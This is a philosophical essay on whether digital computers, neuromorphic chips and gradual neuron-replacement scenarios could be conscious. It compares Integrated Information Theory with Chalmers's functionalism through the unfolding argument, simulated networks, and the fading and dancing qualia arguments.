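The unfolding argument also threatens some functionalist theories. Bubble sort and merge sort produce the same sorted lists by different procedures, so by the same reasoning no theory could make consciousness depend on which procedure a system follows. Yet psychologists routinely infer mental processes from patterns of errors and reaction times, even though a different process could have produced the same data. They prefer the explanation that best fits everything else they know. If this is legitimate in the rest of psychology, defenders of the unfolding argument need a special reason to rule it out for consciousness.

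Doerig and colleagues reply that theories about functions are safe, using global workspace theory as an example. They sketch a feedforward network that keeps information available by copying it from each layer to the next, so that other networks can read it at any stage. They argue that this network still has a global workspace because it still broadcasts information. But a lookup table could match the behaviour of a system with a workspace without broadcasting anything. A functionalist can either say that the table has a workspace too, using the word for a pattern of behaviour, or deny that it has one by relying on an internal difference that behaviour can't reveal.

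In *No Substitute for Functionalism*, Ganesh (2020) distinguishes functionalist theories about a system's overall states from those about how its components encode these states. He proves that substitutions can't refute the first kind, but his proof doesn't cover theories that make experience depend on the components. The proof works because he counts the internal states of two systems as functionally the same whenever they play the same role in producing outputs from inputs. Counting states this way is a clear way to avoid the argument, but it gives up the distinctions that led Chalmers to prefer CSAs and Kanai and Ma to reject their own earlier definition of functional states.

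### First-person evidence

Other critics reject the first premise. Each of us knows about our own experience without measuring it, and we use this knowledge to interpret other people's reports. If an alert person with normal eyesight looks straight at a bright red square, we can be confident that they see it, even if they say nothing, because we would see it in their place and their brain is similar to ours. A feedforward robot is not similar to us in this way, so its reports are weaker evidence.

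In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply that we can measure first-person experience only through reports, brain activity and the relationship between them. They argue that a conviction nobody can check is not scientific data. They are right that private experience can't settle the case of the implant. If the implant sends exactly the same signals to the rest of the brain, the patient will say and remember the same things whether or not the experience of sound is gone.

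But the critics' point about similarity still stands. Reports are evidence of experience only under certain background assumptions. A recording of someone saying "I'm in pain", for example, isn't evidence that the device playing it is in pain. If we trust human reports partly because of how humans are built, the reports of a system built very differently may not deserve the same trust. This doesn't imply that the system lacks experience, and we don't know which similarities matter.

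Herzog and colleagues also argue that IIT undermines itself. If experience can vary while all behaviour stays the same, they say, then experience has no causal power, and we have no reason to trust reports about it. But IIT's axioms are based on such reports.

This goes too far. A mechanical clock and an electronic one can show the same time, but the spring in the mechanical clock still moves its hands. Likewise, even if a feedforward system could produce my reports without any experience, the complex in my brain might still produce them in me. The system that smells ham while reporting a cat is a harder case, because its builder has cancelled every effect of the experience on the report. Defenders of IIT therefore need a reason to think that human brains are not like this. They can point to the role of recurrent networks in human perception and speech, but that evidence does not come from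 the theory's axioms.

### What the argument means for functionalism

Doerig and colleagues present the unfolding argument as support for functionalism. They write that unfolding a network "changes only its causal structure but not its function". This is true if a function is a relation between inputs and outputs, but not if it includes the causal roles of internal parts, because unfolding removes the lasting parts that had those roles.

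The argument therefore counts against IIT only if we accept that systems with the same outputs should have the same experiences, or at least that we should never treat them differently. Chalmers's principle requires neither. An unfolded copy is not a functional isomorph of the original on his formal definition, because it has no lasting region for each part and stops following the rules after step T. The same-size copies aren't isomorphs either, because their parts depend on one another in a different pattern. Organizational invariance therefore doesn't imply that any of these copies is conscious.

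Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance does not imply that an unfolded, feedforward copy of a recurrent system is conscious or that it is unconscious. IIT implies that such a copy has no experience as a whole, which is compatible with Chalmers's principle.

Chalmers, however, wants to count computers that move a value from one memory location to another as implementations, even though this breaks his rule about separate regions. In the unfolded machine, the value of y also moves to a new place at every step. If he relaxed the rule for the computer, he would need a reason not to relax it for the unfolded copy. He might say that the computer applies the same mechanism at every step, whereas the copy has separate wiring for each step and eventually runs out of it. That reply would fit his suggestion that a genuine implementation needs a uniform mechanism. Same-size copies and lookup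 tables don't raise this problem, because they don't preserve the original dependencies between parts anywhere.

### Testing a difference that never shows in behaviour

Even if unfolded copies don't threaten fine-grained functionalism, the question about evidence remains. If a recurrent brain and its feedforward copy would always say the same things, how could we find out that only one of them was conscious?

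Questioning a recurrent system and its feedforward copy could not show that only the recurrent system is conscious. It also could not show that both are, since the copy would give the same answers whether or not it had experiences. The third premise makes it just as hard to confirm that input-output behaviour is sufficient for consciousness as to confirm that it isn't.

IIT's proponents think we can test the theory on humans and then apply it to other systems. *What we are is more than what we do* (Albantakis and Tononi, 2021) accepts that feedforward systems can in principle perform any computation, but denies that they are conscious. Its example is a person looking at a blank screen with a single dot. A camera can also locate the dot, but the person experiences a whole expanse of space, with countless places that touch, overlap or contain one another. The paper argues that if the causal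 structure of part of the brain accounted for every aspect of that experience, we would have a good enough explanation and need no further requirements.

IIT's proponents have begun to work out such an account. Barrett and colleagues explain that, in a grid of connected units, neighbouring units form groups that overlap the way regions of visual space do. In a chain of units connected in one direction, the groups have an order that might correspond to the felt flow of time. If researchers could change those connections in a person and correctly predict how the person's experience of space or time would change, this would be much better evidence for IIT than a general link between complex brain activity and wakefulness.

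Well-tested theories often have implications that nobody can check. We accept physicists' account of the centre of the sun because the same theory succeeds where we can take measurements. IIT doesn't yet have this kind of support. Barrett and colleagues distinguish a strong version of IIT, which identifies experience with the theory's quantities in every physical system, from a weak version, in which researchers look for measures that help explain consciousness in particular experiments. The unfolding argument has little force against the weak version, because that version has no implications about feedforward brains. The strong version does have such implications, but existing experiments on human brains don't favour it over the weak one.

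Even if the predictions about space and time succeeded, a functionalist could attribute the results to the accompanying change in the computation. We would then have to choose between the theories partly by how simple they are and how much they explain. We could not settle the question by testing a feedforward copy, because its reports would be the same on either theory.

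## A digital computer simulating a causal network

Chalmers's principle and IIT don't conflict over feedforward copies, because those copies lose the original's pattern of dependence among lasting parts. An ordinary computer running a simulation is a harder case. It can have a memory location for each part of a network and update each one according to the contents of the others, which looks like the kind of organization Chalmers thinks is sufficient for experience. IIT's proponents have analysed a small computer of this type and concluded that it would not share the experience of the network it simulates.

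### A network of four units and a computer of 117

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares simple networks with a basic stored-program computer that simulates them. Such a computer keeps its program in memory, so it can perform a new task without being rewired. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on the main example, in which a computer of 117 units simulates a network of four two-state units, P, Q, R and S.

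Four data registers (small pieces of memory) hold the current states of P, Q, R and S. The program and instruction registers hold the network's TPM as 64 bits, because each of the network's 16 possible states leads to a new value for each of the four units. At every simulated step, the data registers control a multiplexer (a switch that passes on one of several signals), which selects the next values from the TPM. Buffers store these values until the clock lets the data registers load them. Frequency dividers turn the clock's fast ticks into slower ones, so that the registers change only when the result is ready.

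The computer takes eight updates to simulate each step of the network. The data registers keep their old values until the end of those eight updates, so if we read them once every eight updates, we see the same sequence of states as in the network for as long as both keep running.

| | Network | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates per step of the network | 1 | 8 |
| φs of the whole system | Above zero | 0 |
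| Complexes | One, made of all four units | 24 small ones |
| Φ | High for a network of its size | At most 6 ibits in each complex |

Marshall and colleagues report that the result doesn't depend on which state the systems are in. It also changes very little when the computer simulates a different network, W, X, Y and Z, whose units follow Rule 110. Under this rule, a unit is off at the next step if it and its two neighbours are all on, all off, or if only the left neighbour is on. Otherwise it is on. The new network has a very different cause-effect structure, but the computer still consists of small, simple complexes. One could enlarge the computer to simulate any network, and Marshall and colleagues expect that it would still break up in the same way.

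Findlay and colleagues infer that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, and possibly even our neurons, without having our experiences. Albantakis and Tononi had already claimed that a computer divides into parts with little causal structure of their own, whatever software it runs.

Marshall and colleagues describe the computer and the network as equivalent in their input-output function, but the computer's data registers also depend on one another, through the rest of the machine, just as the network's units do. The registers are therefore component equivalent to the network, unlike the coin-counting circuits or the feedforward copies. They stay in fixed places, so the computer avoids the problem that virtual memory raises for Chalmers's formal definition. If intermediaries and extra steps don't matter, his principle implies that the computer has whatever experience the network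 has. IIT implies that it doesn't, so the two views do disagree about this case.

### How a working simulation can fall apart

The calculation for 117 units is too long to follow by hand, but a six-unit machine can illustrate the problem. It simulates the mutual pair, in which switches A and B copy each other. It has a register and a buffer for each switch, plus a two-unit clock wired like the ring counter. At every update, A's buffer copies B's register and B's buffer copies A's register. Each register keeps its value unless the clock is at 00, when it copies its buffer.

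| Update | Clock | Registers (A, B) | Buffers (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 01 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 11 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 00 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 01 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

After four updates the registers have swapped values, which the mutual pair does in one step. The registers and buffers form a loop, because A's register affects B's buffer, which affects B's register, which affects A's buffer, which affects A's register. Yet the loop has a φs of zero at every moment.

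The clock affects the registers, but nothing affects the clock, so any set of units that includes the clock and something else is reducible in the same way as the one-way pair. We could instead treat the clock as background. Under IIT, we then check whether the registers and buffers have both a cause and an effect among themselves, looking one update back and one update ahead. The buffers affect the registers only when the clock is at 00, which never happens twice in a row, so they have no effect on the registers during at least one of those updates. Cutting the connections from the buffers to the registers makes no difference to that update. Since IIT takes the smaller of the losses that the cut causes over the two updates, φs is zero.

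The clock by itself is a complex with a Φ of 2 ibits. When the registers have just kept their values and are about to keep them again, each register is also a complex with a Φ of 2 ibits, because it affects its own next state. The simulation therefore consists of up to three separate complexes, none of which includes both registers, whereas the mutual pair is one complex with a Φ of 4 ibits.

The 117-unit computer probably has a φs of zero for similar reasons. It also has a clock, and its stored table influences the data registers without being changed by them. But such one-way influences can't be the whole explanation, because they depend on looking at one update at a time. Over four updates, each register in the small machine takes the other's value. So we need to know whether we can treat four updates as a single step under IIT.

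### Changing a register and following the effects

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers argues that a computer simulating a brain neuron by neuron would have a memory location for each neuron, and the value in each location would be a voltage somewhere in the machine. These voltages would affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons do. He thinks that if this pattern is responsible for our experience, it would also be responsible for experience in the computer.

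We can test the claim about causation by intervening on the data registers. Suppose that, in the network's present state, changing P from 0 to 1 would change Q's next state from 0 to 1. If we make the same change to P's register in the computer, the multiplexer receives a different signal and selects a different part of the table. The value 1 then goes into Q's buffer and, when the clock signal enables the update, into Q's register. In a state where P makes no difference to Q, both parts of the table contain the same value for Q, so changing P's register has no effect on Q's. These effects occur whether or not anyone interprets the voltages as a simulation.

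Chalmers is right that the computer contains a real pattern of dependence, unlike a film of the network or a lookup table of its outputs.

The match depends on when we intervene. If we set A's register to 1 at update 1 in the six-unit machine, B's buffer copies the new value, and B's register is at 1 instead of 0 at update 4. If we wait until update 3, B's buffer already holds the old value, so B's register still goes to 0. A defender of Chalmers can reply that an intervention on the simulated network has to come before the machine has used the old value. This seems reasonable, but it means we have to choose the right moments as well as the right parts to find the network's organization in the computer.

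A larger difference appears when we intervene on the parts between the matched components. If we jam the multiplexer so that it always selects the same values, all four data registers stop depending on one another. But in the network, cutting the connection from P to Q doesn't change any influence R has on S. Component equivalence doesn't capture this difference because it covers only the matched parts, not whatever connects them.

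In 2024, Chalmers raised a version of this problem on social media, which Campero and colleagues discuss. IIT represents a system's causal structure as a probabilistic automaton, in effect a CSA with probabilistic rules. Some of these automata have a positive Φ, and an ordinary computer can implement them. IIT also measures integration at every level of description and selects the level with the most. Chalmers therefore asked why the computer isn't conscious at the level of the automaton it implements.

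Campero and colleagues answer that Φ is low at every level, because components such as the central processor mediate the simulated interactions. But mediation can't be the whole answer, because influences between neurons are also mediated at a fine enough grain. One neuron affects another through its axon and through chemicals that cross the synapse. Whether an influence counts as direct depends on which parts we include in the description.

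Chalmers's question is also hard to answer. If we could treat the four data registers as units and eight updates as one step, they would have the same TPM as the network, and so the same φs and Φ. In the six-unit machine, the two registers would have a φs of 2 ibits over four updates. Each register has at most 1 ibit by itself, so exclusion would select the pair, and the simulation would have the same Φ as the original. To deny this, defenders of IIT need to explain why the registers don't qualify as units.

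### Unit-level equivalence

Two systems have unit-level equivalence if they have component equivalence and the matched parts are also each system's own causal units by IIT's criteria. A circuit of relays and a circuit of transistors with the same wiring are equivalent in this sense if the relays and the transistors are the units. According to IIT's proponents, the network and the computer's data registers are not equivalent in this sense.

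*Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) sets out the criteria for macro units, which are larger or slower than the smallest units. One step of a macro unit can last several updates. During those updates, background units can carry influences between macro units, so the criteria also assign each macro unit a share of the background units. Two macro units can't have parts in common, and the same background unit can't carry the effects of both. The paper's reason for both rules is that we shouldn't count the same causal power more than once.

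This seems to be the reason IIT needs. The multiplexer carries the effects of the registers for P, Q, R and S. Under the rule, we can assign it to only one of them, and the others then lose their influence. Intermediaries don't cause this problem if each belongs to a single connection. For example, if we put a relay on each wire of the mutual pair, we can assign one relay to A and the other to B. The rule also fits what happened when we jammed the multiplexer, because one intervention can disrupt several dependencies at once when they share an intermediary.

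The six-unit machine is a less clear case. Each buffer carries only one register's effects, so we can divide the buffers between the registers, but both registers rely on the same clock. It is unclear whether the clock carries their effects or only determines when they occur. If it only determines when they occur, the rule about shared intermediaries doesn't exclude this machine, although some other condition might.

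In a realistic brain simulation, programmers would usually represent a neuron's voltage as a number, which may take up a register of 32 or 64 memory cells. These cells hold different digits and don't normally affect one another, so as a group they have a φs of zero, which is another reason the register can't form a macro unit. A macro unit must also have exactly two states, whereas the earlier version of the theory allowed a neuron to have 256. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues worry that extra states would bring in causal power that belongs to the smaller parts.

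In their paper on artificial consciousness, Marshall and colleagues give two reasons why coarser descriptions of the 117-unit computer also fail to match the network. First, the groups that qualify as units don't correspond to the parts that do the simulating. Second, the computer has bottlenecks, central parts through which most influences pass. A bottleneck lowers φs because φs depends on the weakest cut. If two halves of a machine affect each other only through a few connections, noise in those connections is enough to separate them.

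The 117 units form about 1.7 × 10^35 possible sets, even without counting macro units, so nobody could examine each one. Marshall and colleagues explain that the bottlenecks allow shortcuts. Their conclusion about coarser grains must therefore rest partly on general features of the architecture. This makes the conclusion more useful, since it may apply to much larger computers, but it also makes it depend on the conditions for macro units being correct.

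Those conditions are open to question. Counting the same multiplexer twice when adding up a machine's causal power seems wrong, but it is less obvious that sharing a multiplexer prevents four registers from forming a conscious whole, especially if they depend on one another in every way that the original units do. Brains have shared parts too. A single astrocyte, a type of glial cell, can contact many thousands of synapses. If astrocytes help carry signals between neurons, IIT's proponents will have to assign each astrocyte to one neuron or treat it as a unit in its own right.

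### Kanai and Ma on realization

Kanai and Ma propose a different test for simulated minds. They distinguish merely implementing a computation from intrinsically realizing it, which requires states that matter to the machine's own behaviour. In their terms, a computer simulates a brain if someone interprets its states as representing the brain's states, as meteorologists interpret the numbers in a climate model. It duplicates the brain if it reproduces the relevant material as well as the organization. On their view, consciousness requires realization but not duplication, and a simulation may or may not also be a realization.

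One test for whether a machine realizes a brain's organization requires a one-to-one match between the two systems' states, inputs, possible interventions and possible measurements of internal parts. Every intervention must have corresponding effects in both. If the brain's organization includes a body or surroundings, the machine needs counterparts of those too. A file containing a complete map of someone's neurons would fail because nothing in the file acts on anything else.

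Kanai and Ma prove that if a conscious property depends only on this organization, any system that realizes the organization has that property. They acknowledge that the proof is almost immediate and that the main difficulty is defining what has to match. They also give a version for imperfect copies. Suppose that a difference of size d in organization never changes experience by more than L × d, for some fixed number L. Then a copy whose organization differs from the brain's by less than ε has experiences that differ by less than L × ε. This would allow for rounding errors in a digital simulation, as long as experience isn't extremely sensitive to tiny physical differences.

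They say that a stored-program computer might or might not pass their test. For the 117-unit computer, the result depends on which interventions we include. Changes to the data registers, made at the right moments, each have a counterpart in the network, but jamming the multiplexer does not. In their example of a machine with two registers, they count interventions on the registers and the input, but not on the mechanism that updates the registers. They need a reason for leaving that mechanism out, and it can't just be that the original has no such mechanism, since that is the difference in dispute.

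One of Kanai and Ma's two objections to IIT's treatment of computers is that IIT's proponents first classify the machine as a digital computer and then take its hardware elements as the units. Kanai and Ma regard this as a choice made from outside the system, much like an observer's choice of labels. They suggest that a system's own units might instead be combinations of hardware elements, such as a mixture of several variables.

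Kanai and Ma also object to the reliance on exclusion, allowing that a system might be conscious at more than one grain at once. If so, a simulation could have experiences at the grain of its simulated neurons, whatever is happening among its transistors. They claim only that the case against conscious simulations relies on exclusion, not that they have shown exclusion to be false.

IIT's proponents can answer that they don't favour hardware as such, since the theory compares units of every size. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, the candidates range from brain regions to atoms and anything smaller. A memory register is as much a candidate as a transistor, but it has to meet the same conditions. This answer is good in principle, but the 117-unit analysis takes simple logical elements as the smallest units, even though any physical version of the computer would be made of much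 smaller things.

The suggestion about mixtures also creates a problem for Kanai and Ma. In the rewired version of their two-part machine, p matches x and q is a mixture of x and y, while y is likewise a mixture of p and q. If mixtures can be units, each machine contains the other's units, and the machine with a loop no longer differs from the one without. Kanai and Ma want to preserve differences like this, so they would have to exclude some mixtures, but they leave open how to decide which combinations are the system's own. IIT's ban on shared parts excludes q, because p and q would both need x.

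The case against conscious simulations depends more on IIT's conditions on macro units than on exclusion. If we gave up exclusion but kept those conditions, the four data registers would still not qualify as units, and the simulation would still not be a conscious whole. If we kept exclusion but gave up the ban on shared intermediaries and any other condition that the registers fail, the registers would have the same φs as the network. Under exclusion, the simulation might then count as conscious in place of the computer's smaller complexes. The conditions on units are also the part of IIT that Chalmers's question most directly challenges.

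### Neuromorphic hardware

IIT's conclusion about stored-program computers doesn't apply to every artificial system, because the theory doesn't rule out consciousness in silicon. A neuromorphic chip is a more promising candidate for consciousness than an ordinary processor because its artificial neurons can have their own circuits, work in parallel, and send signals to one another as events occur, instead of waiting for a central processor to read and update them.

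If every artificial neuron on a chip has its own circuit and every connection has its own path, no single multiplexer carries all the signals. Each neuron's circuit might then qualify as a macro unit, though it would still have to meet the other conditions, including integration among its own parts. A chip can be called neuromorphic without having this architecture. If a hundred of its artificial neurons took turns using the same circuit, for example, they would again share an intermediary.

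Marshall and colleagues have proposed to investigate this by modelling a neuromorphic computer and programming it to simulate a small network, as the 117-unit computer did. They list three possible results. The chip might have no significant cause-effect structure, a rich one that resembles the network's, or a rich one unrelated to what the chip is simulating. In the third case, a chip could convincingly simulate someone enjoying a piece of music while having a quite different experience, or the same experience whatever it simulated.

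They also plan to include random variation in both the network and the chip, because IIT's proponents increasingly think that a system needs some indeterminism to have alternatives of its own. To compare the resulting cause-effect structures, they will need a measure that doesn't depend on how the units are labelled.

These calculations will be harder than those for the stored-program computer, because a chip without bottlenecks doesn't allow the same shortcuts. Marshall and colleagues suggest testing only the most promising states and partitions, or using random samples to estimate φs with a margin of error. They would check these methods on networks small enough for an exact calculation. IIT gives a reason to think that neuromorphic chips could differ from ordinary computers, but there is no result yet showing that any of them is conscious.

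### Topology, architecture and material

We could build the four-unit network with relays, transistors wired the same way, a neuromorphic chip, or a program on an ordinary computer.

| Version | Material | Architecture | Causal topology | A single complex, according to IIT? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors in place of relays | Different | Same | Same | Yes, if each transistor is a unit |
| Neuromorphic chip with a circuit for each unit | Different | Similar | Same | Possibly |
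| Program on an ordinary computer | Different | Different | Same, if shared intermediaries are allowed | No |

Any difference between the chip and the computer in the last column would come from the physical routes that connect the units. On the chip, P's circuit can act on Q's circuit along a path of its own, while in the computer, P's register can affect Q's register only through machinery that every other register also uses. The difference wouldn't come from material, since both could be silicon, or from the pattern of dependence among the simulated units, which is the same in both.

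Chalmers's causal topology leaves out how the links between parts work, so it usually leaves out these routes. A more detailed description of the computer includes them. The computer has the network's topology when described at the level of its four data registers, but at the level of all 117 units it has a different topology that includes the clock, the multiplexer and the stored table. Chalmers can accept that both patterns are real, since on his account one object can implement many automata. He could also say that both give rise to experience, if both are patterns of the right sort. IIT's proponents can't say that both do, because the two patterns share physical parts.

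Both sides of this disagreement can hold that organization matters rather than material. A functionalist could say that the organization relevant to experience includes whether the parts really work in parallel, or whether they have separate paths. Campero and colleagues think that requirements about parallel processing conflict with the letter of computational functionalism but not with its spirit. A functionalist who accepted such a requirement could agree with IIT that the 117-unit computer isn't conscious, while rejecting IIT's axioms and its way of measuring integration. But they would still have to explain why a shared route between two parts should affect experience when the parts depend on each other in the same way.

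## Replacing neurons one at a time

We can imagine turning a brain into a computer that simulates it through steps so small that no single step seems to matter. If the person behaves the same way throughout, anyone who thinks only the brain is conscious has to explain what happens to the person's experience along the way. Both of Chalmers's main arguments for organizational invariance start from this challenge.

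### Fading qualia

Suppose the principle is false because silicon can't support experience. A silicon robot could then have the same organization as a conscious person and experience nothing. Chalmers imagines a series of cases leading from the person to the robot.

A surgeon replaces one neuron with a chip that does the same local job. Tiny transducers turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, the chip works out a response, and other devices turn the response back into signals that the neighbouring neurons can use. The surgeon then replaces a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can now communicate through an ordinary digital connection, so they don't need the converters between them. As the silicon region grows, chemical signals remain only at its edges, and eventually there are none left. (Rosa Cao doubts that chips could do everything neurons do, but the principle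 concerns only copies that can.)

The person is at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, watching players in bright red and yellow. The robot, in the same seat, experiences nothing. Across the cases between them, experience must either vanish at a single step or fade gradually.

If experience vanished at a single step, the surgeon could turn a whole field of experience on and off by swapping one neuron for its chip and back again. We could divide that step further, until changing a few molecules was enough to switch the experience on or off. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law contains a jump like this. A tiny cause can have a large effect in a chaotic system, but the system still passes through the values in between, so chaotic dependence would only make experience fade faster.

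If experience faded instead, someone halfway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would see a faint pink where the original person sees bright red, hear the crowd as a distant rumble, and feel only a slight twinge in his head. But because Joe has the same organization as the original person, he would still talk about the brilliant uniforms and complain about the noise. If we define judgments by their function, he would also judge that his experiences are vivid. He would be conscious, rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing and unable to find out.

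Chalmers's case against Joe relies on the observation that conscious beings who have the right concepts and are thinking clearly can generally judge their own experiences accurately. When we fall asleep, our abilities fade along with our experience, and drowsy people don't usually insist that they are wide awake. Dogs have a poorer experience of colour than we do, and they are also worse at telling colours apart. But Joe can still distinguish every shade that has supposedly disappeared from his experience.

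John Searle described a different outcome, in which the patient realizes with horror that they are going blind but hears their own voice calmly reporting something red to the doctors. This patient would know what they were experiencing but be unable to report it. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could cause the horror. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, and Searle doesn't suggest that the chips are having the new thoughts.

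Chalmers concludes that experience doesn't fade and that the robot is therefore conscious. He allows that experience could fade gradually, but rejects this because he finds Joe implausible. His argument may look like the old puzzle in which removing one grain at a time seems to prove that a single grain of sand is a heap, but it doesn't assume that one neuron can never make a difference.

### Dancing qualia

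The robot might still be conscious but see blue where the person sees red. Someone halfway through the replacement might then see purple and call it "red". They wouldn't be seriously mistaken, because they could still experience as many differences between shades as before. Chalmers therefore needs a second argument to rule out this possibility.

Chalmers considers the series at intervals of 10%. The change from experiencing red to experiencing blue is too large to divide into ten unnoticeable steps, so at least two neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences even though they differ in no more than a tenth of the brain. Suppose we build the silicon version of that tenth and install it as a backup in the first of the two systems. Both circuits receive the same signals, and a switch determines which one affects the rest of the brain.

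The person looks at a red apple, and when we flip the switch, the apple looks blue. If we flip the switch back and forth, the colours "dance", but the person notices nothing. The rest of the brain receives the same signals either way, so the person doesn't hesitate or remark on anything odd. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's mistake, because the change is sudden and happens while the person is paying full attention. The same argument works against absent qualia if the silicon circuit makes the colours faint instead of blue.

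Chalmers adds that if such changes were possible, they might be happening to us already, since the molecules in our neurons change constantly without affecting what the neurons do. We assume that our colour experiences aren't changing in this way because we assume we would notice.

Chalmers limits the replacement to a small part of the brain because replacing half of it might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with the present one. He accepts that this doesn't exclude every change in experience. Dark red might become very slightly darker, for example, or colours might change at the edge of vision, where the person isn't paying attention. But he thinks it would be arbitrary for organization to determine experience everywhere except in such cases. According to Mogensen, Chalmers has since come to regard fading qualia as the stronger of the two arguments.

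### From separate chips to a single demon

The two arguments most directly challenge views on which consciousness depends on what a system is made of. IIT isn't one of those views, so its implications for the series depend on how the surgeon builds the replacements.

Suppose a separate chip replaces each neuron and is wired to the same neighbours. The chips are component equivalent to the neurons, but they are unit-level equivalent only if each chip qualifies as one of the system's causal units. An ordinary digital chip may not qualify, because it has some of the features that broke the simulating computer up into smaller systems, namely a clock that nothing else affects and memory cells that don't affect one another. If the chips do qualify, and the neurons were the units of the original brain, then IIT implies that the experience stays the same. The replacement is therefore a problem for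 IIT only if the chips don't qualify.

If some chips qualify and others don't, the result is still strange. Two chips could respond identically to every signal even though only one had suitable feedback inside it. No other part of the brain could detect the difference, but under IIT that difference could determine whether the person had any experience. If we connected one chip of each kind to Chalmers's switch, the experience might change with every flip, although both chips were silicon.

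Now suppose the surgeon moves the chips' work, one chip at a time, to a single processor that keeps a register for each former neuron. Shanahan describes a similar procedure in which tiny robots in the brain send each neuron's incoming signals to an external computer and deliver the computer's response. Once the computer simulates two connected neurons, it also simulates the connection between them. Shanahan adds this step because IIT seems to require physical feedback, and replacing only the neurons would leave that feedback in place.

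The processor makes the registers depend on one another as the neurons did, so component equivalence still holds after the move. Unit-level equivalence ends when two neurons first share the processor, because IIT doesn't allow one intermediary to carry the effects of both.

The loss of direct connections also matters for IIT's account of felt space. *Integrated information theory* explains that, in a grid of units, a group of neighbours contributes to the cause-effect structure because we can't divide it without cutting a direct connection, while a scattered group contributes nothing because we can separate its members without losing information. On the processor, no register connects directly to any other, so the registers for neighbouring neurons are no more closely linked than those for distant ones. If IIT's account of felt space is right, someone whose visual neurons had all moved to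 the processor would lose the visual experience of space but could still catch a ball. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2015) predict that even a computer running a faithful simulation of a whole brain "would experience next to nothing".

Chalmers takes the series further in *The Conscious Mind* to respond to Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a program by hand. Searle thinks this shows that running a program is not enough for understanding. Chalmers starts with a Chinese speaker looking at a red apple and replaces each neuron with a tiny demon that responds to signals as the neuron would. One demon then takes over the work of two neighbours, recording the state of each on a slip of paper. The demons keep combining their jobs until only one is left, dashing around the skull to update billions of slips, each where a neuron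 used to be.

Chalmers accepts that the demon carries every influence from one slip to another. A mark on one slip affects the demon, which changes a neighbouring slip. He thinks these are still causal relations, with the same pattern as those in the original brain. The demon is only a "causal facilitator", and a simple lookup table could do its job. He concludes that the system of slips sees red and understands Chinese, although the demon need not do either.

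The slips are component equivalent to the neurons, because each has its own place and depends on the others in the right way. But they are not unit-level equivalent, because they all share the demon. So according to IIT, the demon's own brain may be conscious, but the slips aren't. Chalmers also imagines the demon memorizing everything on the slips, and says two minds would then exist in the same physical space. IIT's exclusion rule forbids this if the two minds share any units.

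IIT may exclude the Chinese speaker's experience even before the demons start combining their jobs. At that stage, each neuron has its own demon and the demons share nothing, but each demon has a brain. If each of those brains has a higher φs than the whole assembly, exclusion implies that the skull contains billions of conscious demons and nobody who sees the apple. So a replacement part can be either too simple or too complicated inside to preserve the original experience.

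| Replacement | Component equivalent? | Unit-level equivalent? | What IIT implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate chip for each neuron | Yes | Only if each chip qualifies as a unit | The same experience if the chips and the neurons are the right units |
| One shared processor | Yes, through the processor | No | Little or no experience |
| One demon updating slips of paper | Yes, through the demon | No | Perhaps a conscious demon, but no experience in the slips |

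### The middle of the series according to IIT

Shanahan expects IIT's supporters to say that consciousness fades gradually as Φ falls. But the exclusion rule could make it change suddenly, even if the φs of every set of units changed smoothly. Suppose the φs of a large set of neurons falls from 3 to 2 during the move to the shared processor, while the φs of a smaller set within it stays at 2.5. Once the large set's φs drops below 2.5, the smaller set replaces it as the complex, and whatever the other neurons contributed to the experience disappears at once.

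This gives IIT a possible answer to Chalmers's complaint about arbitrary jumps. Sebastián and Martínez imagine that the vividness of experience follows an equation under which vividness can collapse when the number of active neurons falls slightly. Mogensen objects that they give no positive reason to think experience works this way. IIT's supporters do have a reason to expect jumps, because a rule they already accept for other purposes implies them. This will be less persuasive to anyone who doubts the rule.

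IIT also has a reply to the worry that our experiences might already be changing without our noticing. According to IIT, a change in a neuron's molecules doesn't alter experience as long as the brain's units and their effects on one another stay the same. Chalmers says that only functional organization provides a principled place to draw the line between changes that matter and changes that don't, but IIT has a principled reason to draw it at these units and their effects instead.

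Even with these replies, the series still includes a case like Joe's. Suppose the smaller complex left after a sudden change doesn't include the neurons for colour. The person is still conscious and still describes the red and yellow uniforms in detail, but no longer experiences those colours. If IIT is right about shared processors, it implies that someone can be conscious, rational and badly mistaken about their own experience.

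### Shanahan's twin

Shanahan imagines that Giulio Tononi, who first proposed IIT, undergoes the whole procedure without knowing it. This "Twin Tononi" still defends the theory and insists that he is conscious. Then he sees a scan showing that his biological neurons are inactive and that a computer is performing all their functions. He can doubt the scan, deny that he is conscious, or give up his opposition to functionalism.

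The twin can't reasonably doubt the scan, and he is unlikely to deny his own consciousness, because Tononi and Koch begin with the claim that each of us is absolutely certain of being conscious. He is left with functionalism. The original Tononi has to say that his twin is wrong, and that the twin's most certain belief, that he is conscious, is false.

Shanahan then supposes that we can switch back to the biological neurons. We torture the twin, who screams and begs for mercy, and then restore the original, who remembers everything. According to IIT, the twin was barely conscious and so could hardly have suffered. Shanahan offers the original $10,000 to go through it again, with the memories erased before the biological neurons take over. He doubts that even the most committed supporter of IIT would accept.

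He may be right, but refusing wouldn't show that the supporter secretly rejects the theory. Someone 95% sure of IIT would still face a one-in-twenty chance of real torture.

Shanahan's point about self-knowledge is more serious. If you legitimately claim to know that you are conscious, your consciousness should be part of what causes the claim. On IIT, a high Φ should therefore be part of the cause. We could build a system that calculated its own Φ, and if we rebuilt it from parts that gave it a low Φ, it would correctly report that it wasn't conscious. But people don't calculate Φ before saying they are conscious. Tononi and his twin make the same claim through matching chains of cause and effect, and neither would say anything different if his Φ were different. Shanahan therefore asks why only Tononi's claim counts as knowledge.

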